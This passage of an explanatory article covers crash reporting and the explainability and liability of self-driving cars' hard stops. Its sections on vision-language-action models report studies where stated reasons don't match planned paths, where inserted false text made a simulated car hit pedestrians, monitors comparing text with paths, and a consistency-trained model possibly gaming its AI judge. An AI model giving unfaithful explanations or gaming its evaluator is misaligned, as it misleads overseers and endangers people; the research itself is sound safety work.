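| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, where the ADS car struck something or was the only vehicle | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
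| Lesser damage, where another vehicle struck the ADS car | No report | No report |

When several results apply, the company must meet the strictest deadline. A company that doesn't report on time, fully and truthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A car can be involved in a reportable crash without touching anything. The order's definition of a crash includes cases where the car's braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision. When a robotaxi stops with nothing in its way, its operator may have to report a crash if the driver behind swerves into a parked car, but has nothing to report if that driver stops in time.

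NHTSA added the exemption in the last row of the table to filter out minor crashes in which another vehicle ran into a stationary automated car, because such reports had rarely helped its investigations. The exemption also removes reports of low-speed bumps that happen after phantom braking brings the car to a stop. It will complicate comparisons like Jang's ratio of striking to struck cars, since operators must still report minor crashes in which their own car did the striking. Jang's comparison with human drivers ended in 2024, before the change.

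In May 2026, NHTSA responded to comments on whether to renew the reporting programme in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It declined to require reports of near misses or successful automated interventions because they would increase the burden on companies. The agency expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year and allows two hours for each, so reporting every hard stop individually could add a lot of work. NHTSA also declined to add fleet mileage, arguing that the programme is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Without near misses or mileage, nobody can use these reports to calculate how often a fleet brakes unnecessarily.

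NHTSA also decided not to have the reports independently verified. It argues that checks would delay information it needs while evidence is fresh, and that it already compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints, and investigates further where necessary. This is reasonable for an early warning, but the Cruise crash shows that an incomplete first report can affect what a regulator knows during the most important days. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give critics another chance to press for changes.

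### Gaps in the public reports

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may claim that three items are confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written narrative. NHTSA can reject a claim. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that these details can be critical, and that the narrative in particular helps researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. The objection is strong for hard stops, because the form's fixed fields can record that the car was slowing down, but only the narrative has room to explain why.

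Narratives that companies do publish often leave out facts they have entered elsewhere on the form. Jang had a language model read each narrative and judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The instructions named injuries, airbags and police attendance as reasons to answer yes. Jang then looked for crashes where the model answered no even though the form recorded one of these facts:

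| Fact recorded on the form | Crashes | Model answered no and narrative didn't mention the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Airbag deployed | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police agency named | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

The true number of omissions is probably higher, because if a narrative left out an airbag but mentioned an injury, the model would have output "yes" and the missing airbag wouldn't appear in the last column.

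An omission may be innocent, since whoever fills in the form has already ticked a box for the airbag and may see no need to repeat it. But a reader who relies on the narrative still misses the information. The wording can also mislead about who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed the automated car striking the other vehicle, but the model's reading of the company's account matched in only 7. Some of that gap may be the model's own error, but Jang attributes it to the way operators frame events.

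The fixed fields have problems too. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching the 2021–2024 data only for "None" would return 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Tow-aways are also a poor guide to severity, because operators have a car towed if it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

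### What a complete log leaves out

If the operator of the car in the opening scene released all of the car's recordings, the log might show that the software detected an object 20 metres ahead, estimated a 60% probability that it was a pedestrian, predicted that it would enter the car's path and commanded full braking. The camera images might show that the object was only a shadow. An investigator could then be confident that the stop was a false alarm and that the mistake began in perception.

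The log still wouldn't show why the network gave a shadow a 60% probability of being a pedestrian. After the Cruise crash, Exponent could explain why the car pulled over, because engineers had prescribed that response to a side impact. The record that the software briefly detected the woman's legs and then failed to classify them shows where perception failed, but not what in the image or the network caused the failure.

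## Explaining why a learned system braked or swerved

Suppose the car in the opening scene brakes hard beside the parked van because its network has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. Engineers have several ways to explain such a stop, and each would give the passenger a different answer. The answers in this table are invented:

| Method | What it might give for this stop | Where the answer comes from |
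|---|---|---|
| Display of intermediate outputs | A pedestrian drawn on the screen, 20 m ahead | The objects the perception software detected |
| Attention map | A bright patch over the road beside the van | The parts of the image that carried most weight |
| Sentence learned from human reasons | "The car stops because someone is crossing" | What people wrote about similar videos |
| Reason written before the path | "Stop for the pedestrian emerging from behind the van" | Text the driving model produces before it chooses a path |
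| Counterfactual | "Without the shadow, the car would have driven on" | Re-running the scene with one thing changed |

Only the counterfactual explanation mentions the shadow. The sentences about a pedestrian are wrong, since there was none, but they could still partly reflect why the car braked. If the network classified the shadow as a pedestrian and braked because of that, the sentence correctly reports the software's conclusion. If a separate process produced the sentence by guessing what usually makes cars stop, the sentence has nothing to do with the braking. A passenger who looks out of the window may notice that there is no pedestrian, but can't tell which of these happened.

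### Displays and attention maps

The simplest way to explain a manoeuvre is with a screen that shows the objects the car has detected. If the car brakes on an empty road just as a pedestrian appears on the screen, the passenger can guess that the car detected someone who wasn't there. But the planner may have braked for something else in the scene. Even if engineers train an end-to-end network to list objects as an extra output, the part that chooses the path doesn't have to use that list.

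An attention map shows which parts of the camera image a network weighted most heavily. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network with built-in attention to steer from camera images, using 16 hours of driving from three datasets. They then masked the highlighted areas to test whether the steering changed. Some areas made no difference, and they dropped these as spurious.

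That experiment is now old and covered steering rather than braking, but it still shows that a bright patch on a map is only a possible cause until changing that part of the image also changes the output. The map also shows where the network was responding, but not how it classified what was there. A patch over the shadow would look much the same whether the network had classified the shadow as a pedestrian, a pothole or a dog.

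### Sentences learned from people

A written explanation can name the object that made the car brake or swerve. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a dataset of nearly 7,000 driving videos. Annotators described what the driver did in each video and why, for example that the car slowed because the light ahead was red. The researchers used these descriptions to train a network that explains a driving network's actions.

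The researchers compared two versions of the explanation system. One tied its text to the image regions the driving network was attending to. The other, which they called a rationalisation, worked only from what the car did. Neither version is guaranteed to give the real reason, because the training sentences came from people who had watched the videos and didn't know what the drivers were thinking. A network trained this way learns to give the reason a person would find natural. For a car that stops beside a parked van, that reason is probably a pedestrian, even if the software was responding to something else.

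### Models that write a reason before a path

Newer systems, called vision-language-action models, take in images and produce both text and a path for the car. The British company Wayve released LINGO-1, which commented on driving, in 2023, and LINGO-2, which also drives, in 2024. NVIDIA introduced Alpamayo-R1 in 2025 and has since released Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. Much of the recent testing uses Alpamayo models because researchers can download several of them. The results may not apply to the private software in Waymo's or Tesla's cars.

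*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how the first Alpamayo model works. A vision encoder turns the camera images into numbers that a language model can process. The language model then writes its reasoning, and a separate component generates the car's path. In Alpamayo 1.5, the reasoning is normally a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and the path covers the next 6.4 seconds.

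The sentence comes before the path but may not cause it. The component that generates the path also receives information from the images, so it can generate the path without using the sentence. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, describes other designs in which the text and the path both come from the same visual features and the path doesn't depend on the text.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Text can be functional without being faithful. For example, training a model to describe the scene might improve its vision even if it never uses the descriptions. Foutter and colleagues define a strictly faithful model as one in which each step depends only on the step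 before:

P(text and path | images) = P(description | images) × P(justification | description) × P(decision | justification) × P(path | decision)

In such a model, changing the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" would have to produce a right turn, even if the images showed a straight road. A car that fully met this standard would probably drive badly, because a short decision such as "slow down" can't convey the exact curve of a lane. It is more realistic to require that the decision to brake depends on the stated reason, while the details of the path still come from the images.

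### Changing one thing and re-running the scene

A counterfactual explanation doesn't rely on the model's own account. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar et al., 2024) describes a method called CEMA, which goes back to a moment before the car acted and simulates many ways the scene could have developed. It then looks for the factors that best separate the simulations in which the car took the action from those in which it didn't, and states the most important ones in a sentence. In simulated traffic, CEMA correctly identified the causes even with many other vehicles present.

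A simple measure of a factor's effect is:

effect = P(car brakes | factor present) − P(car brakes | factor absent)

Suppose engineers re-run the shadow stop 100 times with slightly different sensor noise, and the car brakes 90 times. They remove the shadow and it brakes 4 times. They put the shadow back, remove the van, and it brakes 88 times. Removing the shadow lowers the braking rate by 86 percentage points and removing the van lowers it by 2, so the shadow is the main cause.

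Removing one thing at a time can mislead when there are several causes. If a shadow and a plastic bag were each enough to make the car brake, removing only one would not prevent the braking, so neither would look like a cause. If the network mistakes a dark shape for a pedestrian only when the shape is next to a van, removing either would prevent the braking, so each would look like the whole cause. Engineers therefore have to test combinations as well, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

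The method also needs the exact version of the software that was running, detailed sensor data and a realistic way to edit the scene, but it can give an answer that doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) also uses counterfactual scenarios, in this case to estimate how far the behaviour of a system that caused harm was consistent with intending that harm.

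It would be quicker to ask the driving model what it would have done if the shadow hadn't been there. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer such questions. It divided the things visible in a scene into three groups. Active things, such as a red light ahead, affect the car now. Dormant things, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, could soon affect it. Distractors, such as a car parked well out of the way, have no plausible way of affecting it.

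The benchmark has 7,285 questions, including some about what would change if something were removed from the scene. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best scored 70.6%, and four of the 13 scored below chance, which is about 46% for this mix of yes-or-no and four-option questions. The models that answered well were no better than the others at changing their paths when the scene changed. The answer key contains some errors, since a language model drafted the scene descriptions and human reviewers had to edit 46% of them. But the gap is large enough to show that asking a model cannot replace re-running it.

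### Testing whether the text steers the car

Researchers can test whether a written reason affects the car's path by changing the text and leaving the images alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They recorded the text each model wrote for a scene, edited it, fed it back and let the model generate a new path. One edit replaced "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the road ahead was clear and the car should keep its speed.

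A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also fed in a paraphrase of each original text and subtracted its effect:

effect of the edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

They measured the change as the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. For scale, they also blanked out the cameras:

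| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.04 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.11 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m | 3.28 m |

The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. For AutoVLA and ORION, having some text mattered more than what the text meant. Replacing ORION's decision with a different one changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did. A sentence from either model is therefore poor evidence of why the model braked.

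Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence changed its path barely more than paraphrasing it did, but contradicting the sentence shifted the path by about 0.6 metres. The model can apparently work out its usual path from the images alone, but a sentence that conflicts with the images still shifts the path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) supports the idea that the model can plan without the text. Removing the reasoning slightly improved planning for Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA, and made it slightly worse for OneVL.

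Even for Alpamayo 1.5, the model most sensitive to the text's meaning, contradicting the text had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras sets a high bar for comparison, because no driver could do much without seeing the road. The text could also have a modest effect on the average path and still determine whether the car brakes in the few scenes where braking is in question.

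In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) looked at braking more directly. They ran three of the same models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. On an empty road, they replaced each model's text with a false report of an obstacle, or with other text, then measured how far ahead the model planned to drive.

The meaning of ORION's text turned out not to affect its driving. Its usual text had seemed trustworthy because statements about speeding up or slowing down nearly always matched what the car did. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of another drive, and the planned distance over three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. It fell by 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by 0.85 metres when they replaced the text with repetitions of the word "depicts". ORION's text and actions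 agree because both depend on the same images, not because one causes the other.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. A false report of a pedestrian shortened its planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 metres, equivalent to braking at only about 0.17 m/s², and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting a false report of a stopped car, the effects added up but didn't produce an emergency stop. After 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal, which is equivalent to steady braking at about 1.2 m/s², far below the 5 m/s² of an emergency manoeuvre.

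False text could also prevent a stop. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Text therefore seems to matter most when the visual evidence is weak, as it would be with a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van.

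Alpamayo's developers didn't train it in this simulator, so the unfamiliar images may have made it rely more on text than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effects as an upper limit. They also point out that the text can help explain the driving only if it affects the driving, in which case a mistake in the text can cause a crash.

### Reasons that don't match the scene or the path

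Researchers can also compare a model's text with its path without editing either. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model had stated that it would move left or right, then checked which side its planned path ended on:

| Model | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

On this evidence, the direction stated by the Alpamayo models predicts their path no better than a coin toss, though the measure may understate its accuracy. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan was to nudge left around a bin. Its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the direction the car was facing because the road curved right, but the car did move left relative to its lane. Small movements within a lane are easy to misjudge in this way, and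 the Alpamayo models often describe small movements.

Yu and colleagues allowed for the road's shape. They collected 150 pairs of sentences and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes built from real drives. They first judged, without seeing the path, whether each sentence matched the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. A third failed, mostly because they described something that was absent or got its details wrong. One cited a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane.

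For the 100 sentences that passed, the researchers checked whether the path did what the sentence described. It didn't in 26 cases, which left 74 of the original 150 pairs, or 49%, with both a sound reason and a matching path. The researchers chose their scenes for variety, so this result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary driving. A single person also made most of the judgements. The model's sentences were sound in 40 of 52 cases when it was following another vehicle, but in only 3 of 8 when it was giving way. Eight cases is a small sample, but giving way is closer to what the car in the opening scene has to do.

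A mismatch between the sentence and the path can be a warning that the path is unsafe. Of the 26 paths that contradicted a sound sentence, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues built monitors that use a second AI model to compare the sentence with the path. The best one flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. Braking at every alarm would cause many needless stops, so such a monitor is better suited to finding cases for engineers to review.

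Removing an object from the images gave more encouraging results. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had given as the reason for its plan, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and then reran the model. They tested three models, with 104 to 164 objects for each. The new text never treated the erased object as still present, so the text does respond to what the cameras show. However, the new path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the model's text changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

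In *Lost in Fog* (2026), researchers disturbed Alpamayo-R1's camera images in eight ways across 1,996 clips. When the disturbance changed the model's stated reason, the path shifted by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. A change in the reason is therefore a useful sign that something is wrong. But the result doesn't show that either change caused the other, because a badly disturbed image could change the reason and the path separately.

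Foutter and colleagues tried to train a driving model to be more consistent. They used Google's Gemini model to check whether each step of the reasoning followed from the one before, trained a smaller model to imitate those judgements, and rewarded the driving model when its reasoning passed. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a model trained only to drive accurately, but its paths were about 4% less accurate. Gemini also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every consistency check and still choose its path by a process other than its stated reasoning.

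Another approach is to control how much the text influences the car's path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes an adjustable setting that does this, and reports better driving in a simulator and on a Waymo benchmark. This may be a sensible way to deal with unreliable text. But if the setting varies during a drive, an investigator would also need to know its value at the moment the car braked to judge how much the text influenced the braking.

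### Why emergencies are harder to explain

Language models write text one piece at a time, and the car keeps moving while they do. By the earlier calculations, the car in the opening scene could wait at most 0.57 seconds before braking fully. If its model spent a second writing an analysis first, the car would travel 13.9 metres in that time and hit the pedestrian. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* describes long written reasoning as too slow for real-time driving, which is one reason designers have shortened it or moved it out of text.

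A one-sentence explanation takes less time to generate than a longer one. NVIDIA has reported that Alpamayo-R1 takes about 0.1 seconds to produce its output in road tests. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. But one short sentence has no room for details such as that an object might be a shadow or that a van blocked the view.

*Counterfactual VLA* (2025), from NVIDIA and two American universities, describes a model that drafts a plan, considers what would happen if it followed the plan, and revises it if necessary. To save computation, the model checks its plan this way only in difficult scenes. The paper reports a 20.5% improvement in safety scores. An emergency would presumably count as difficult, though, so the extra computation would come when the car has the least time for it.

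Emergencies are also rare in training data, so a model has seen few examples of how to respond to one or describe it. Foutter and colleagues tested this by editing sudden hazards into 66 driving scenes, including fires on the road, vehicles coming the wrong way and falling cyclists. They counted how often the text and the path each responded properly, and how often the two did so together:

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, and consistently |
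|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Trained to drive accurately | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 generated an explanation that it would yield, but it steered without slowing down. The model trained to drive accurately generated an explanation that it should slow down, but it sped up. The advantage of the model trained for consistency is small, about two of 66 scenes (7.6% is five scenes and 4.6% is about three). None of the models had trained on AI-edited images, so all of them may have done worse than they would with real hazards. Even so, these results give little reason to trust a written explanation of an unusual emergency stop.

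The model that writes the reason may not be the system that applied the brakes. If a separate safety layer overrides the planner, the planner's last sentence might be "Keep lane since the road is clear" as the car brakes hard. That mismatch is obvious, but a tenth of a second later the model writes a new sentence, and its input now shows the car slowing sharply next to a van. It may then produce a plausible reason for a stop that the safety layer caused. Manalu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues compared the text with the path the model planned, so their tests wouldn't detect this.

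Engineers can avoid the problem by recording which component issued the braking command and taking the explanation from that component. If it was a rule-based safety layer, a faithful explanation is easy to give. The car could report, for instance, that an object was inside the stopping distance for two scans in a row. The passenger would then learn which rule stopped the car, but not whether the object was real.

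### What explanations do to people

Most of these methods give answers that engineers can use, but a passenger has less time and no access to the software. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) tested short spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Just before the car braked, drivers heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both.

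In Koo and colleagues' study, drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and they drove better with it than with a description of the action alone. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. The drivers were still responsible for the car, so a message could help them act. A robotaxi passenger can't act on the message, so it can only change how they feel about the ride. The messages in the study also came before the braking, which isn't possible when a pedestrian appears without warning. The stop may then last less than two seconds, and explaining it would take almost as long.

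*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on real roads, using mixed-reality equipment to overlay them on passengers' view. Showing passengers what the car had detected increased their trust, perceived safety and awareness of the surroundings, even though it didn't explain why the car acted as it did.

Gyevnar and colleagues found that CEMA's explanations increased trust and that participants rated them as highly as good explanations written by other people. These explanations had a sound causal basis, but people can't see inside the planner, so they may prefer an explanation without judging its accuracy.

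Accurate information can make passengers uncomfortable. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a driving simulator and varied how specific the car's explanations were. Passengers became more anxious when specific explanations revealed mistakes in the car's perception. A company that wants calm passengers therefore has some reason to prefer "Stopping for an obstacle" to "Stopping for a pedestrian" when the car detects a pedestrian who isn't there.

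A false explanation may raise trust as much as a true one, but probably only when people can't tell that it is false. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated rides with accurate or mistaken explanations. Mistakes lowered people's comfort, satisfaction and confidence in the car, and worse mistakes lowered them further. People even rated the driving as worse, although it was identical. However, these participants could compare the explanations with the road in front of them.

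*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which people received food recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one that conveyed no information, or none. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones, which suggests that people might also trust a self-driving car whose explanations tell them nothing. With only 30 participants in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference, and its result may not apply to false explanations, which it didn't test.

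If a car brakes for a shadow and its passengers are told it braked for a pedestrian, one who was watching the road might lose trust in the car, while one who was reading a phone might accept the explanation and trust the car more. A direct test would show people the same hard stop with the road hidden and give them the true cause, a plausible false one or no explanation. Asking them afterwards to predict when the car will next brake would also show whether they understood the car's behaviour or only felt reassured.

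## Who answers for the manoeuvre

An explanation that satisfies a passenger doesn't settle who should pay for an injury or repair the software. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. By this definition, whoever is responsible after a hard stop must explain what happened, let others check the explanation, and bear the consequences.

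A record helps with the first two duties if outsiders can read it. An explanation helps with the first, but it also needs checking, and outsiders can check it only if they can test it, for instance by re-running the scene. Neither a record nor an explanation ensures that anyone is penalised. Cruise had a detailed record of its San Francisco crash but gave regulators an incomplete account, and the penalties came only after others had checked that account.

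A record can sometimes show that the driver overrode the system, without anyone having to explain a neural network. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla driver in Texas who crashed into a family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator.

### From a careless driver to a trained network

When a human driver injures someone, a court usually asks whether the driver took as much care as a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The injured person must also show that the lack of care caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution when:

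B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the loss if that harm occurs. Suppose slowing down outside a school takes a driver ten seconds, worth about 5 cents, and removes a one-in-a-million chance of an injury costing $1 million. The expected loss is $1, which exceeds the 5-cent burden, so not slowing down is careless. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it resembles the comparison behind a braking threshold.

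A court judges a human driver's conduct and doesn't need to know what happened in the driver's brain. It is difficult to treat a network the same way because a network has no legal duties and no money, so the court has to look for a person or company behind it. The people who designed the network made the relevant choices, such as which data to train on and where to set a threshold, months before the crash. Many courts also judge a driver less strictly in a sudden emergency, because the driver had no time to think. Engineers did have time to think about pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, so it is hard to see why their company should get the same allowance.

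Human drivers settle trade-offs case by case, while an automated car's designers must settle them for every vehicle at once, as Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. The 18 experts they interviewed consistently put safety first but were more flexible about traffic rules, for instance when a car has to cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist. A court that examines one manoeuvre may find it reasonable but miss a bad policy that the whole fleet follows.

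Product liability law avoids some of these problems by judging the product instead of the driving. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests that Florida's courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product isn't reasonably safe without it.

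The second test is hard to apply to a learned planner because nobody can easily describe a reasonable alternative to billions of trained numbers. Claimants therefore have good reason to challenge the parts around the network instead, such as the driver-monitoring system or the rule about which roads the car may use.

### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human even when that person had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers instead, because the operator takes the blame. In two of her examples, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, public accounts focused on the operators'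 mistakes.

The Uber crash in Tempe is a good test of this argument. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges over the death of Elaine Herzberg, though Uber reached a private settlement with members of her family.

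This outcome fits Elish's argument well. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, programmed a one-second pause into its software and cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had done little to counter this.

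But Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death, and she was streaming a show when she should have been watching the road. Elish's argument can hold even if the operator was at fault, though it is stronger as a claim about how people divide blame than as a defence of Vasquez.

A driverless car has no operator in the seat, so if it brakes suddenly and is hit from behind, the person blamed may be the driver who hit it. In many places, courts start by presuming that whoever ran into the back of another car was at fault. That presumption is sensible when the car in front stopped for a good reason. If it stopped because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the driver behind may need the car's log to overcome the presumption, and the company that has the log may be the driver's opponent in court.

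### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is about a car that didn't brake. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was responsible for watching the road. He was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph (100 km/h), above Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction, crossed to the far side and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

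The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists what the two sides agreed on before trial. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact, and the car did not indicate why. The sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking (AEB). The plaintiffs' own engineering expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that AEB should have activated.

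In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report that a video later reconstructed from the car's data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The plaintiffs also claimed that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet. The table converts these distances into times and the braking needed to stop, assuming the car held a steady 62 mph until braking began and the brakes acted without delay.

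| Event | Distance to impact | Time to impact | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the Tahoe (plaintiffs' claim) | 107 m | 3.8 s | 3.6 m/s² |
| Video shows a vehicle detected | 52 m | 1.9 s | 7.4 m/s² |
| Autopilot shuts off | 46 m | 1.65 s | 8.4 m/s² |
| Video shows a pedestrian detected | 35 m | 1.3 s | 10.9 m/s² |

If the radar claim is right, the car could have stopped by braking at less than 5 m/s², the threshold for an emergency manoeuvre. At the moment the video shows it detecting a vehicle, only immediate hard braking would have stopped it in time. By the time it detected a pedestrian, it could no longer stop in time and would have hit the Tahoe at about 51 km/h even if it had braked at 8 m/s².

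The plaintiffs didn't need to explain why the car didn't brake. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two design arguments the judge let the jury consider. One was that Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, despite instructions in the owner's manual not to. The other was that the car did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months, each of which disabled Autopilot because he wasn't attentive. He could cancel a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive.

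Tesla had serious counterarguments. McGee admitted that he knew it was his job to respond to a stop sign. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and that keeping Autopilot off that road wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But Missy Cummings, who also testified for the plaintiffs, thought the stricter monitoring Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot that day. The strikeouts are the strongest evidence against Tesla, because the company had recorded McGee's misuse and let him continue.

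### The missing crash data

The dispute over the crash data concerned the second duty, letting others check the account. After a serious crash, a Tesla packages its camera and Autopilot data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla handed over some video and logs but maintained throughout that it had never received the complete snapshot. In May 2024, it told the court that it had no more log data to produce.

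That summer the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the plaintiffs' technical consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, strongly opposed this because starting the computer could trigger an update and destroy evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

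Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. It said it had searched its indexes for the car's identifiers, found nothing and reasonably concluded that the car had never sent the file. The plaintiffs accused it of deliberately hiding the data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Judge Beth Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

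Tesla's lawyer then told the jury that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car failing to warn its driver that the road was ending. Both readings are plausible, so the recovered data showed what the car had detected but didn't settle who was to blame. Recovering the data also took luck. The police had kept the computers for five years, and the hacker says he couldn't extract the same data from a car that crashed today because Tesla has tightened access.

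### The verdict and the appeal

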